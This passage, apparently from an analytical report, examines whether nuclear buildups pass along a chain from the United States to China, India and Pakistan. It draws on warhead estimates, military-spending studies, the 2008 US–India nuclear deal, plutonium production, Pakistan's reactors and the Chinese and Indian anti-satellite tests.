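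In December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on four organisations over Pakistan's long-range missile work, including the state-owned complex that develops its solid-fuel missiles. The next day Jon Finer, then deputy national security adviser, said that if trends continued, Pakistan would be able to hit targets far beyond South Asia, including in the United States. Officials later told outside experts that this capability was "several years to a decade" away. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded. Ali had written years earlier that Pakistan had no strategic ambitions outside its region.

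Some evidence supports the American claim. Chinese companies under US sanctions specialise in light composite materials for the casings of large rocket motors, and Pakistan built a new test stand for such motors between 2021 and 2023. Kristensen and colleagues say this fits the claim but does not establish that Pakistan intends to build an intercontinental missile. A larger motor could also help a medium-range missile carry several warheads. A flight test well beyond 2,750 kilometres would be much stronger evidence, because Shaheen-III can already reach all of mainland India.

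If Pakistan wants an intercontinental missile, India is unlikely to be the reason. Pakistan may fear that the United States would try to seize or disable its nuclear weapons in a crisis, and the Pentagon has reportedly made plans to remove them if Pakistan lost control of them. The missile would then be a direct reaction to the United States, without China or India in between. The United States might respond with more homeland missile defence, and China would have to account for those interceptors too.

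## Whether warhead counts and military spending show the reactions

If each state in the chain adds warheads because the one before it did, estimates of their stockpiles over time should show it. The table below uses SIPRI's estimates from *World nuclear forces, 2008* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen, 2008), its 2015 and 2020 yearbooks, and Kristensen and Korda for 2026. The counts include warheads in reserve but not retired ones. Where SIPRI gives a range, changes are calculated from the midpoint.

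| State | 2008 | 2015 | 2020 | 2026 | Change 2008–15 | Change 2015–20 | Change 2020–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,300 | 4,700 | 3,800 | 3,700 | −600 | −900 | −100 |
| China | 240 | 260 | 320 | 620 | +20 | +60 | +300 |
| India | 60–70 | 90–110 | 150 | 190 | +35 | +50 | +40 |
| Pakistan | 60 | 100–120 | 160 | 170 | +50 | +50 | +10 |

The American stockpile fell by 1,600 warheads over these 18 years while China's grew by 380, so China was not matching American warhead numbers. If it was reacting to the United States, it was to something else, such as interceptors or precision weapons. Some of the American reductions also made little physical difference. In December 2007 the Bush administration announced that it had cut the stockpile to nearly half its 2001 level, but Kile and colleagues explain that it did so mostly by transferring ownership of warheads from the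 Defense Department to the Energy Department. Most of the weapons were to stay at their bases for several more years.

Since 2020 China's stockpile has grown by 94%, India's by 27% and Pakistan's by 6%. India's growth slowed as China's sped up. India added ten warheads a year between 2015 and 2020 and fewer than seven a year after that, while China's additions rose from 12 a year to 50. Pakistan's fell from ten a year to fewer than two. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) expected that both South Asian stockpiles could pass Britain's by the mid-2020s. Neither has reached Britain's 225, though this is partly because Britain dropped its plan to cut to 180.

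### Fading, lagging or changing the weapons

The warhead counts are hard to reconcile with a steady reaction along the chain. Between 2008 and 2015 the increases got larger along the chain, from 20 warheads in China to 35 in India and 50 in Pakistan. In the latest column they get smaller, as they would if the reaction faded at each step. India added 0.13 warheads for each one China added, down from 0.83 in the previous period and 1.75 in the one before, and Pakistan added 0.25 for each Indian one. It seems more likely that India and Pakistan spent the earlier years building up new arsenals, and that Pakistan is now close to finishing.

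India may also not have had time to respond to most of China's buildup. Kristensen and Korda counted 350 Chinese warheads in January 2022, so 270 of the 300 added since 2020 have appeared in the last four years. The fictitious one-way chain from the section on arms race models allows for such a lag, with ratios of 0.3 for India and 0.8 for Pakistan. If both countries were in balance in 2020 and China's stockpile then grew as SIPRI estimates, India would have added about 31 warheads by 2026 in this model and Pakistan about 7, compared with real increases of 40 and 10.

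This fit should not persuade anyone, although it is surprisingly good for made-up numbers. The same ratios predict that India would have added about 11 warheads between 2008 and 2020, but it added about 85. Whatever explains that increase could also explain the latest 40 warheads.

If China stopped building today, the lagging explanation predicts that India would still add about 37 more warheads by 2031, while the fading explanation predicts that it would add hardly any in response to China. Since China is unlikely to stop, the two explanations may stay hard to tell apart for years.

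Third, states may react by changing the types of weapons they have more than the number. India has fielded two new types of land-based missile since 2020, Agni-IV and Agni-V. Together they account for 32 warheads, most of the increase of 40, and both have ranges better suited to China than to Pakistan. China may have done something similar earlier. It had been able to put several warheads on one missile since the early 1980s but, according to Kristensen and Korda, did not do so until 2014. In 2013, Kristensen and Norris warned that American missile defences in the Pacific, together with India's plans for MIRVs, could push China to take this step. The change is hard to see in China's 2015 total of 260 warheads.

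This third explanation best fits the weapons India and Pakistan have built, including Pakistan's Ababeel and Babur-3 missiles. It is also the easiest to accept too readily, because almost any new missile can be described afterwards as a response to something. India began work on its long-range missiles well before China's recent expansion. To test the explanation properly, a researcher would have to predict which weapon India would build in response to which Chinese one, and by when.

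### How reliable the counts are

SIPRI's analysts infer the number of warheads from forces and fissile material. NTI (2021), a Washington non-proliferation group, warns that this method cannot give highly certain numbers for India. The method also makes changes in quality look like changes in quantity, because analysts usually assume that a new missile comes with a certain number of warheads.

Different assumptions could remove almost all of India's estimated increase of 40 warheads since 2020. The current estimate of 190 includes 26 warheads that India might have produced for missiles it has yet to field, and 16 that depend on each Agni-V carrying three warheads instead of one. Without these, the total would be 148, slightly below the 2020 figure, though that figure probably also included some stored warheads. Pakistan's increase of 10 is even less certain, because eight of its 170 warheads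 are for a missile that it has probably not deployed.

Analysts have made much larger revisions. The yearly series by Norris and Kristensen reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives China 400 warheads for 2005 and 200 for 2006. The figure fell because the analysts had new information, not because China had dismantled anywhere near 200 warheads. In 2004 the Chinese foreign ministry had said that China had the smallest arsenal of the recognised nuclear-weapon states, which implied fewer than Britain's 200 or so. Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux* (2005) noted that most estimates were then around 400, but preferred a figure of about 100. In a statistical test using the old series, China would have appeared to disarm while India armed.

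Even estimates of the US stockpile can be wrong. Early in 2014 Norris and Kristensen estimated it at 4,650 warheads, and the government then declassified the real number, 4,804. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported this error of 154, which was larger than India's or Pakistan's entire arsenal at the time. Kristensen and colleagues say they are less confident in their estimates for China than in those for the United States, and less confident still in those for India and Pakistan. So the counts are least reliable at the Pakistani end of the chain, where the reaction would be smallest if reactions weaken along it.

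The Pentagon and SIPRI date China's buildup differently, so their figures imply different dates for when India should have started reacting. The Pentagon's 2020 report put China's stockpile in the low 200s, about 100 below SIPRI's figure for that January. Its 2022 report put it at more than 400 warheads, when SIPRI's latest figure was 350. China roughly doubled its arsenal in about two years and has tripled it since 2020 by the Pentagon's estimates, while SIPRI's show it barely growing in those two years and still not quite doubling since 2020.

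Agreement between sources does not help much either, because SIPRI and the Nuclear Notebook share their lead authors, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on China often build on each other's estimates without readers realising it. SIPRI also says that each year's data replace everything it published before, so the table above, which combines four editions, may partly reflect changes in what analysts knew.

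### Tests using military spending

Most statistical tests use military budgets instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) observed in a paper on India and Pakistan that spending is fairly easy to track and to measure consistently over time. But it is a poor measure of nuclear weapons because most of a military budget pays for other things.

The standard survey is *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007). Researchers usually estimate some version of Richardson's equations, and the results have been disappointing for most pairs of countries. Estimates for the United States and the Soviet Union depend on how researchers set up the equations, and repeated attempts on Greece and Turkey have not found a clear race.

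India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have fairly consistently found a reaction. One way to look for it is to test whether the two military budgets are cointegrated, meaning that each drifts over time but some combination of them keeps returning to the same level. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) tested a version in which the speed of the return can depend on whether the combination is above or below that level. This might happen if, for example, Pakistan raised spending quickly when it fell behind but cut back slowly when it had spent more than usual. Cointegration shows that two budgets move together in the long run, but it does not on its own show that either country is reacting to the other.

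In regressions on Indian and Pakistani data from 1972 to 2020, higher spending in one year tended to reduce a country's spending in the next. This could be Richardson's damping, or it could come from errors in the data, since a budget overestimated one year will appear to fall the year after.

Two findings count against a simple spending race between India and Pakistan. The political scientist Ido Oren reanalysed the rivalry in 1994 using the level of hostility between the two countries, and the apparent arms race disappeared. On that view, a crisis makes both governments spend more, and neither is reacting directly to the other's budget. The gap between Indian and Pakistani spending also grew considerably between 1998 and 2016, according to figures in the Pakistani paper for Brookings, whereas it should have stayed roughly constant if Pakistan were responding in proportion to Indian spending.

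Pakistan may have reacted more cheaply, with nuclear weapons. Dunne and Smith argue that researchers concentrate on races in which both sides buy more of the same thing because these are easier to estimate, but that races in which the sides buy different things may matter much more.

There is less evidence for China and India. *A model of military spending of India and Pakistan* (Chatterji, 2008) contains an equation in which India reacts to Pakistan and China, with a separate coefficient for each, which is the right form for a state in the middle of a chain. But Chatterji notes that Chinese spending data are hard to obtain and suggests using index numbers or proxies if necessary. The model also relies on spending being an adequate measure of mistrust, which Oren's result puts in doubt.

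Leaving China out can also distort the estimate for India and Pakistan. If Chinese pressure makes India spend more while Pakistan spends more for its own reasons, a two-country regression will attribute India's whole increase to Pakistan. Dunne and Smith conclude that researchers can no longer study two countries without considering the wider strategic setting.

### Growth and shocks that look like reactions

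Economic growth alone can make two countries' military budgets look connected. Suppose China's economy grows by 9% a year and India's by 6%, and each government spends a fixed share of national income on its military, regardless of what the other does. A regression of the logarithm of India's spending on the logarithm of China's would still fit perfectly, as if India raised its budget by 0.68% for every 1% increase in China's.

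Measuring spending as a share of national income, or comparing how far each country departs from its usual growth, would remove this false result. Neither step helps with shocks that hit both countries at once. A war between India and Pakistan raises both budgets, and a jump in the price of imported weapons or fuel can do the same. Checking which budget moves first, as researchers often do to separate cause from effect, can mislead because governments plan ahead. Pakistan tested its Ababeel missile before India tested MIRVs, so a comparison of dates would make Pakistan the leader even if it developed Ababeel out of fear of Indian missile defences.

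Economists have also applied factor models to SIPRI's spending data. They estimate unseen influences that move many countries' budgets together, allow some countries to respond more strongly than others, and look for reactions in the spending these influences don't explain. This is sensible for an isolated pair of countries, but in a chain that begins with the United States it could remove the reactions themselves, because American military spending is an influence that many countries share.

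### What a test of two links would need

Panel studies, which follow many countries over many years, have enough data to estimate an average reaction. Dunne and Smith suggest using such averages to work out the spillover costs when one country raises its military spending. Spatial models let each country respond to a weighted average of its neighbours' or rivals' budgets, but they assume transmission along a chain instead of testing it. If the estimated response is 0.3 and each state watches only the one before it, the model gives a second-link effect of 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), whether or not India has ever passed anything on to Pakistan. An average across all countries is also little help in judging whether this particular chain has a weak link in the middle.

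A test would have to start with a change unrelated to the rivalries among China, India and Pakistan, such as American interceptors bought because of North Korea. It would then have to show that China reacted, that India reacted to what China did, and that Pakistan reacted specifically to that part of India's buildup. But Washington also deals directly with India and Pakistan, through arms sales, sanctions and nuclear agreements. If an American decision affects Pakistan by one of these routes, that effect doesn't show whether the chain exists.

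The expected effects are also small. In the fictitious one-way chain, 100 extra American interceptors lead Pakistan to add about 7 warheads after fifteen years, and a single SIPRI revision could change the count by more than that. Records of when India ordered a missile, approved a submarine or started making more plutonium, and of what officials said in private about why, would be more useful than warhead totals. Researchers could also test their method on countries that should have no effect. If it showed India reacting to changes in the French arsenal, they would know that it was picking up something else.

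Nobody appears to have published a test like this for the four states. The existing statistical work supports a reaction between India and Pakistan, subject to the doubts Oren raised, but gives no usable estimate of how much an American or Chinese buildup affects Pakistan's. Until someone produces one, the best evidence will probably come from single events with known dates, where researchers can compare each state's plans before and after.

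## Effects of the 2008 US–India nuclear agreement on Pakistan and China

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the US–India civil nuclear agreement on 18 July 2005, and their governments completed it in October 2008. It let India import reactors and uranium for electricity without giving up its nuclear weapons. Pakistan objected that the imports would help India build more bombs. If Pakistan built up its arsenal in response, it was reacting to the effect on India of an American policy intended partly to balance China, even though China had not built up its own forces first.

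### The agreement and the waiver

Most suppliers had refused to sell India nuclear technology since its 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and did not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear facilities. Bush promised to change American law and to seek an exception from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. Perkovich (2005), in *Faulty Promises*, described the wider American aim as getting the world to accept India as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons.

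In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to inspection. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) examines the separation plan India presented in March 2006. India was running or building 22 power reactors. Six of these, supplied by the United States, Canada and Russia, were already subject to inspection or would be under their contracts. India offered to open eight more to inspection in stages by 2014 and kept the other eight outside inspection.

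India also kept out its reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, and its breeder reactors, which are designed to make more plutonium than they use. It agreed that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor Canada had supplied. India alone would decide whether to class any reactor it built later as civilian.

On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver from its rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The group decides by consensus, so China, a member since 2004, could have blocked the waiver but did not.

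American officials were fairly open about wanting a stronger India. The Arms Control Association quotes one as saying that the goal of a 2004 accord was to "help India become a major world power" and that the US government understood the military implications. In *Indo-US Civil Nuclear Deal*, an analysis from an Islamabad institute, Jaffer (2019) concludes that the civilian trade was a cover for arming India against China.

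That claim goes further than the evidence. A critical American essay, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *A Realist Case for Conditioning the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, accused the agreement's supporters only of "hinting" that a larger Indian arsenal could help balance China. In testimony published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Einhorn, who later co-led the Brookings project, called the American gains mostly speculative. In his view, the United States had given India nearly everything it wanted in the hope that it would benefit from a partnership later.

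### Could imported uranium free Indian uranium for bombs?

In 2006, India was mining too little uranium to fuel its reactors and was drawing the rest from a shrinking reserve. An Indian official had told the BBC in July 2005 that the country had fuel only until the end of 2006. Importing uranium for civilian reactors would let India use more of its own in reactors closed to inspectors. In December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, recommended that India declare as many reactors civilian as possible and save its own uranium for making weapons plutonium.

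The table uses estimates by Mian and colleagues, in tonnes of uranium a year. They put existing production at about 300 tonnes and expected new mines to raise it to between 450 and 500.

| Situation | Indian uranium needed | With existing mines | With new mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 475 | 175 short | – |
| All reactors then under construction running, no imports | 615 | 315 short | 115–165 short |
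| Civilian reactors on imported fuel, after 2014 | 380 | 80 short | 70–120 to spare |

India would therefore have uranium to spare only if it had both the imports and the new mines, which local people opposed.

An ordinary Indian power reactor can turn spare uranium into weapon-grade plutonium if its operators change the fuel about seven times as often. Fuel left in longer builds up more plutonium-240, which can set off a bomb's chain reaction too early. With these more frequent fuel changes, a 220-megawatt reactor would use 222 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32 and make up to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The spare 70 to 120 tonnes could run one reactor partly in this way.

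| Source of weapon-grade plutonium | Kilograms a year | Warheads a year, at 5 kg each | Effect of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | about 9 | about 2 | India agreed to close it in 2010 |
| Dhruva, the other weapons reactor | 20–25 | 4–5 | None |
| One power reactor, using the spare uranium | 60–100 | 12–20 | Imports make it affordable |
| First large breeder reactor | about 130 | 26 | None; India would have kept it outside inspection anyway |

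The agreement could have roughly tripled or quadrupled India's output of weapons plutonium before the breeder started. Recycling uranium from spent fuel could cut the extra uranium needed to run one reactor full-time for weapons from 190 tonnes a year to 130.

Tellis (2006) had already argued against this kind of forecast in *Atoms for War*, published in June 2006. He estimated that India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could, so it was evidently not trying to build the largest possible arsenal. He also argued that a lack of uranium would not have prevented it from doing so. If the eight uninspected reactors devoted a quarter of their cores to weapons plutonium for the rest of their working lives, they would make 12,135 to 13,370 kilograms, enough for 2,023 to 2,228 weapons at six kilograms each. India's reactors would then need at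 most 35,690 tonnes of uranium in total, and India had reserves of 78,000 tonnes. He attributed the uranium shortage to too few mines and mills, a problem India was already fixing.

The two analyses disagree less than they appear to. Mian and colleagues credited India with larger reserves than Tellis did, about 96,500 tonnes, but they were asking how fast India could mine the uranium. At 300 tonnes a year, mining the 35,690 tonnes in Tellis's calculation would have taken almost 120 years. Tellis has turned out to be right about the reserves. By December 2024 India reported 425,570 tonnes of uranium oxide, five times the 2005 figure, according to South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine of the Stimson Center. However, the ore is low-grade, and India still imports fuel.

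Even without imports, India could have run one power reactor for weapons if it was willing to lose electricity. The extra 190 tonnes of uranium this required each year would have fuelled about six reactors of the same size in normal use. The agreement greatly reduced that potential loss of electricity, even if Tellis's figures for reserves are right. Tellis also argued, according to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2006), that any trade with India frees some resources for weapons, so objecting to uranium imports on that ground would rule out all trade. But imported uranium replaces Indian uranium far more directly than imported machinery or grain would.

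Some people expected the agreement to restrain India. Mistry and Ganguly, in *The US-India Nuclear Pact*, predicted that closer ties with Washington would reduce India's need for a much larger arsenal. A 2010 article from CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, complained that the agreement barred India from ever testing again and forced it to dismantle the CIRUS reactor.

### What India has made since

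No published estimate shows the large increase in weapons plutonium. Mian and colleagues put India's stock at about 500 kilograms in 2006. If CIRUS had added 45 kilograms before it closed and Dhruva had continued to produce 20 to 25 kilograms a year, India would have had roughly 900 to 1,000 kilograms by the start of 2025. Using the spare uranium from 2015 onward would have raised the total to between 1,500 and 2,000 kilograms. Kristensen and Korda's chapter gives 730 kilograms, plus or minus 170, which is below even the forecast without imports. The 2006 forecast probably assumed that the weapons reactors would run more of the time than they did.

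This comparison has a serious weakness. The estimate comes from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose *Countries* page on India attributes all of the country's weapon-grade plutonium to the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors. If India had secretly used a power reactor to make plutonium for weapons, the estimate would miss that plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) thought that a smaller part of India's weapons plutonium came from power reactors.

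The number of warheads can't settle the question either. Eastern Eye reports that the Federation of American Scientists assumes about four kilograms of plutonium per warhead, which makes India's stock enough for 140 to 225 warheads. At the five kilograms that Mian and colleagues assumed, India's estimated 190 warheads would need 950 kilograms, more than the top of the estimated range for its stock. Either Indian warheads use less than five kilograms each, or India has more plutonium or fewer warheads than analysts think.

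Still, plutonium does not seem to limit India's arsenal. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports the Federation's view that India is unlikely to make many more warheads than its launchers can carry, which fits Tellis's argument. Closing CIRUS also removed enough plutonium production for about two warheads a year, although the reactor was fifty years old by then and India would have had to replace it eventually. India reportedly plans a new reactor the size of Dhruva.

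India also has a large stock of reactor-grade plutonium, which it separates from spent power-reactor fuel. Kristensen and Korda's chapter estimates the uninspected part at 11 tonnes, give or take six. Mian and colleagues allow eight kilograms for a simple bomb, so 11 tonnes would be enough for nearly 1,400 bombs. Reactor-grade plutonium is harder to use in weapons than weapon-grade plutonium, but India reportedly exploded a device made from it in 1998. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) does not count the stock as directly available for weapons, because India uses it as breeder fuel.

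Higher estimates of India's potential arsenal count plutonium that has not been extracted from spent fuel. For example, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published a figure of 2,000 possible warheads, which included such plutonium, according to the Carnegie Endowment. India has had trouble running its reprocessing plants steadily, so it could not quickly turn this plutonium into bombs. The agreement has also slowed the growth of this potential stock by opening more reactors to inspection, which cut the yearly production of uninspected reactor-grade plutonium from about 2,200 kilograms to 1,250.

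The 2006 forecasts were most wrong about the breeder reactor. India expected to finish it in 2010 and build four more by 2020, but the reactor first achieved a sustained chain reaction on 6 April 2026, and the other four are not running. South Asian Voices now estimates that the reactor could produce 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 35 warheads at four kilograms each, and that five such reactors could produce enough for 175 warheads a year. These estimates assume that India would use all the weapon-grade plutonium for bombs. It would then have to keep replenishing the reactor's core from its stock of reactor-grade plutonium, leaving less fuel for the later breeders it says it wants.

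The same article argues that the breeder must have a military purpose, since its electricity will cost 80% more than that from India's ordinary reactors. The cost alone proves little, because expensive prestige projects are common in nuclear energy and India conceived its breeder programme in the 1950s. Better evidence comes from Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's atomic energy department, who said in 2006 that the breeders had to stay off the civilian list partly to maintain India's minimum deterrent. Washington accepted a plan that left the breeder uninspected, though the agreement didn't create it.

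### Pakistan's plutonium reactors

Pakistan asked the United States for a similar agreement in 2005 and was refused. In April 2006 the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, chaired by President Pervez Musharraf, said the agreement would let India make much more weapons material in its uninspected reactors, and that Pakistan would meet its own deterrence needs. That month Pakistan's ambassador in Washington said his country would join a moratorium on producing fissile material if the United States could arrange one.

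Pakistan had begun expanding its plutonium production at Khushab before the declaration. The dates below for the second, third and fourth reactors are approximate and come from satellite images.

| Step | Begun | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Khushab-1 | 1985 | 20 years before the announcement |
| Khushab-2 | 2000–2002 | Before the announcement |
| Khushab-3 | 2006 | After the announcement, before the waiver |
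| Khushab-4 | 2010 | After the waiver |
| Pakistan's refusal to begin treaty talks | 2009 | After the waiver |
| Construction of Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 | 2011 | After the waiver |

Only the third and fourth reactors at Khushab could be responses to the agreement. The second was easy to mistake for one because outside analysts revealed it in July 2006. All four were running at the start of 2025, and South Asian Voices puts their combined heat output at 186 megawatts. Mian and colleagues assumed that the first reactor made 12 kilograms of plutonium a year from 50 megawatts. At that rate, the four could make about 45 kilograms a year. If they are similar in size, the agreement can account for at most half of this, enough for four to five warheads a year.

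The agreement probably accounts for less. Pakistan had reason to want more plutonium anyway, because plutonium allows lighter warheads than uranium does, which suit cruise missiles and short-range weapons such as Nasr. Building the second reactor also gave Pakistan a design and a workforce it could use again. An official Pakistani decision to build four reactors, made before the agreement was announced in July 2005, would show that the agreement caused none of them. A decision after the announcement to add the last two, citing India's power reactors, would be good evidence that the agreement caused those two.

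South Asian Voices stresses that India's uninspected power reactors have 39 times the capacity of the Khushab reactors, but acknowledges that power reactors and dedicated weapons reactors produce weapons material at different rates. By the assumptions above, Khushab could make about twice as much weapon-grade plutonium each year as Dhruva. Pakistan's stock of separated plutonium has also grown faster than India's. Mian and colleagues estimated that Khushab had produced 92 kilograms by 2006, and Kristensen and Korda's chapter puts Pakistan's stock at 620 kilograms, give or take 210. On these figures, Pakistan added about 530 kilograms while India added about 230.

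So Pakistan may have reacted to India's capabilities more than to its actions. That can be sensible, since Pakistan needs years to build a reactor and might not notice if India switched one of its own to weapons production. It would also make the usual way of measuring a response ratio useless here, because Pakistan's additions would be a response to an Indian increase that had not happened. More inspections in India might then reduce Pakistan's reaction even if India kept all its warheads.

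### The blocked fissile material treaty

A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban further production of fissile material for weapons. Governments would negotiate it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto. They agreed on a mandate for talks in 1995, but Pakistan already wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks as well as future production, and India did not. Other disputes blocked progress for most of the next decade. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the Bush administration decided in 2004 that nobody could verify a cut-off treaty effectively.

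In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament finally adopted a programme of work that included talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistan accepted the programme at first, then blocked it, and has refused to let negotiations start ever since. It argues that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's lead, and that the 2008 waiver increased that lead.

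The argument depends on India's 11 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium. In 2006, Mian and colleagues estimated that India had enough weapon-grade plutonium for about 100 warheads and that Pakistan had enough uranium and plutonium for a little over 80. By early 2024, Pakistan had enough for at least 308 simple warheads, well above the current range for India. Although these estimates use different methods, a ban on further production of fissile material would now probably favour Pakistan unless India used its reactor-grade stock or its breeder reactor for weapons.

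South Asian Voices' *Addressing South Asia's Fissile Material Conundrum* proposes putting all uninspected civilian stocks and production facilities in South Asia under IAEA inspection and including them in the treaty. If India accepted this and Pakistan still refused to negotiate, the waiver would look like an excuse for that refusal. For now, the waiver seems to be partly a cause, since it gave Pakistan a new grievance and Pakistan's firm opposition began within a year. But Pakistan's complaint about stocks is older than the agreement, and its veto has given it time to overtake India in material for simple warheads.

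### China's reactors at Chashma

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred new reactor sales to Pakistan, which, like India, does not accept inspection of all its facilities. When China joined the group in 2004, it had already built one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to supply a second. In November 2005, four months after Bush and Singh's announcement, China argued that any new terms for trade with India should be open to Pakistan too. The United States and several other members opposed this.

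China never obtained a waiver for Pakistan. It sold two more reactors anyway, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and argued that a commitment from before 2004 covered them. The United States disputed this but did not stop the sale, and the reactors started up in 2016 and 2017.

China's justification makes it harder to call the sale a response to the US–India agreement, because an agreement announced in 2005 cannot have prompted a commitment made before 2004. If the commitment was a pretext, the waiver may well have encouraged China, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group had just made an exception for India and was in a weak position to object. Proof of a contract from before 2004 would settle the question, but the terms of the supposed commitment are not public.

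China also had a commercial motive. In 2013, Dalton noted that Pakistan was the only foreign customer for Chinese power reactors, and an industry hoping to export needs working examples abroad. But China had to offer Pakistan extremely generous loans, so it probably valued the relationship as well as the sale. The US–India agreement seems to have made the sale easier to defend, though the trade was already well established.

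The Chashma power reactors add little to Pakistan's arsenal directly, since the IAEA inspects them. The agreement was meant partly to balance China, but China did not visibly enlarge its own arsenal in response. Its estimated stockpile barely grew between 2008 and 2015.

India's breeder reactor may now be a better test of Pakistan's reaction than the uranium imports, because it could produce more fissile material than the imports were likely to make possible. South Asian Voices suggests that the breeder could lead Pakistan to reconsider how fast it produces fissile material. Pakistan is already starting up a second military reprocessing plant, at Chashma, but France had agreed to supply a plant there in the 1970s before pulling out. A fifth reactor at Khushab would be stronger evidence of a reaction to the breeder, especially if Pakistan began building it after India started separating weapon-grade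 plutonium from the breeder.

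## Anti-satellite tests from China in 2007 to India in 2019

China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007, and India did the same in March 2019. Pakistan has never run such a test. Secrecy about plutonium and warheads makes it hard to tell when one state has reacted to another, but governments can't hide the destruction of a satellite because other countries track the debris.

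### How the weapon works

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a rocket that carries a homing device, called a kill vehicle, into the path of a satellite. The kill vehicle separates from the rocket, finds the satellite with its own sensors and steers into it. It never reaches orbital speed, but the collision is fast enough that it needs no explosive. In India's test, the two objects met at 9.8 kilometres per second, a speed at which each kilogram carries as much energy as about 11 kilograms of TNT.

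Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) explains that interceptors designed to hit missiles in the middle of their flight work in almost the same way as anti-satellite missiles. *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a rule of thumb that a missile able to carry a kill vehicle 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. A satellite is often an easier target than a missile because it follows a predictable path and releases no decoys, and the attacker can choose when to fire. However, the attacker needs good tracking to know exactly where the satellite will be. Most early-warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, far beyond the reach of nearly all existing interceptors.

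A state that builds this kind of missile defence therefore also builds most of an anti-satellite weapon. India's test used an interceptor from the missile defence programme that worries Pakistan, although India probably meant the test mainly as a signal to China.

### Four destroyed satellites

Each state destroyed one of its own satellites. The figures below come mainly from FAS, the Secure World Foundation and Tellis's *India's ASAT Test* (2019). ThePrint's *Anti-satellite missile* gives the altitude of the Russian target.

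| Date | State and target | Weapon | Altitude | Trackable debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2007 | China: Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | SC-19 | 865 km | over 3,500 pieces |
| February 2008 | United States: USA-193, a failed reconnaissance satellite | SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor | about 250 km | about 175 |
| 27 March 2019 | India: Microsat-R, launched two months earlier | PDV Mark-II interceptor | about 283 km | about 130 |
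| 15 November 2021 | Russia: Kosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite | Nudol | 480 km | over 1,500 |

China's 2007 test was the first destruction of a satellite in more than two decades, according to the Japan Times' *China's anti-satellite weapon test* (2007). It also did by far the most lasting damage, because debris at that altitude takes decades to fall. Tests by the four states produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, and 2,773 were still in orbit by early 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). About nine-tenths of the pieces still in orbit probably come from China's test.

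India chose a low target for its 2019 test so that the debris would fall quickly. Its officials said all of it would come down within 45 days, but the collision threw some pieces above 1,000 kilometres, and the last piece took over three years to fall.

The American interception came 13 months after China's test, and some analysts saw it as a reply. The US government said that the satellite's toxic fuel could hurt people when it fell. *Still Lost in Space?* (2023), a study of the Chinese and Indian tests, cites Nicholas Johnson, then NASA's chief scientist for space debris, who wrote that the decision had nothing to do with China. As an insider, Johnson was well informed but not neutral. Whatever the motive, the United States had shown that it could use an existing missile defence interceptor against a satellite.

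### What prompted China

Many analysts think China was reacting to the United States. American military documents under President George W. Bush stressed "space superiority" and "space control", and Chinese strategists concluded that weapons in space were inevitable. They also feared that American missile defences would cancel out China's nuclear deterrent. Tellis has argued that China wanted to exploit the American military's dependence on satellites, especially in a war over Taiwan.

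Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis heard a different explanation when they interviewed Chinese people familiar with the programme. In their account, as summarised in *Still Lost in Space?*, China began the research in the mid-1980s to keep pace with American and Soviet anti-satellite work. By 2007 the technology was mature, and the project's managers, under pressure to show results, probably lobbied for a test. They may have chosen a satellite as the target because it was easier to hit than a missile.

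The Chinese foreign ministry took twelve days to acknowledge the 2007 test, and the government had promised in a white paper the year before to protect the space environment. This suggests the armed forces consulted few people outside their own ranks, though the top leaders almost certainly knew.

On either account the United States influenced China, but through different actions. If Kulacki and Lewis are right, China would probably have tested even if Bush had dropped his plans for space. The American influence would then date from about twenty years before the test, and China's motive would be closer to imitation, or acquiring a weapon because leading powers have it. Their account explains the timing better, although people inside a weapons programme have a reason to describe a provocative test as routine engineering. A record showing that Chinese leaders approved the test in response to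 a particular American decision would count heavily against their account.

### India's twelve-year delay

India had built its satellites mostly for development, including broadcasting, weather forecasting and telemedicine. According to a 2011 article from the Carnegie Endowment, China's test was mainly a warning to the United States, but it also pushed New Delhi to think about weapons in space. In September 2009 Krishnaswamy Kasturirangan, a former head of the Indian Space Research Organisation, said that India had spent "a huge sum" on its satellites and now had to find ways to protect them.

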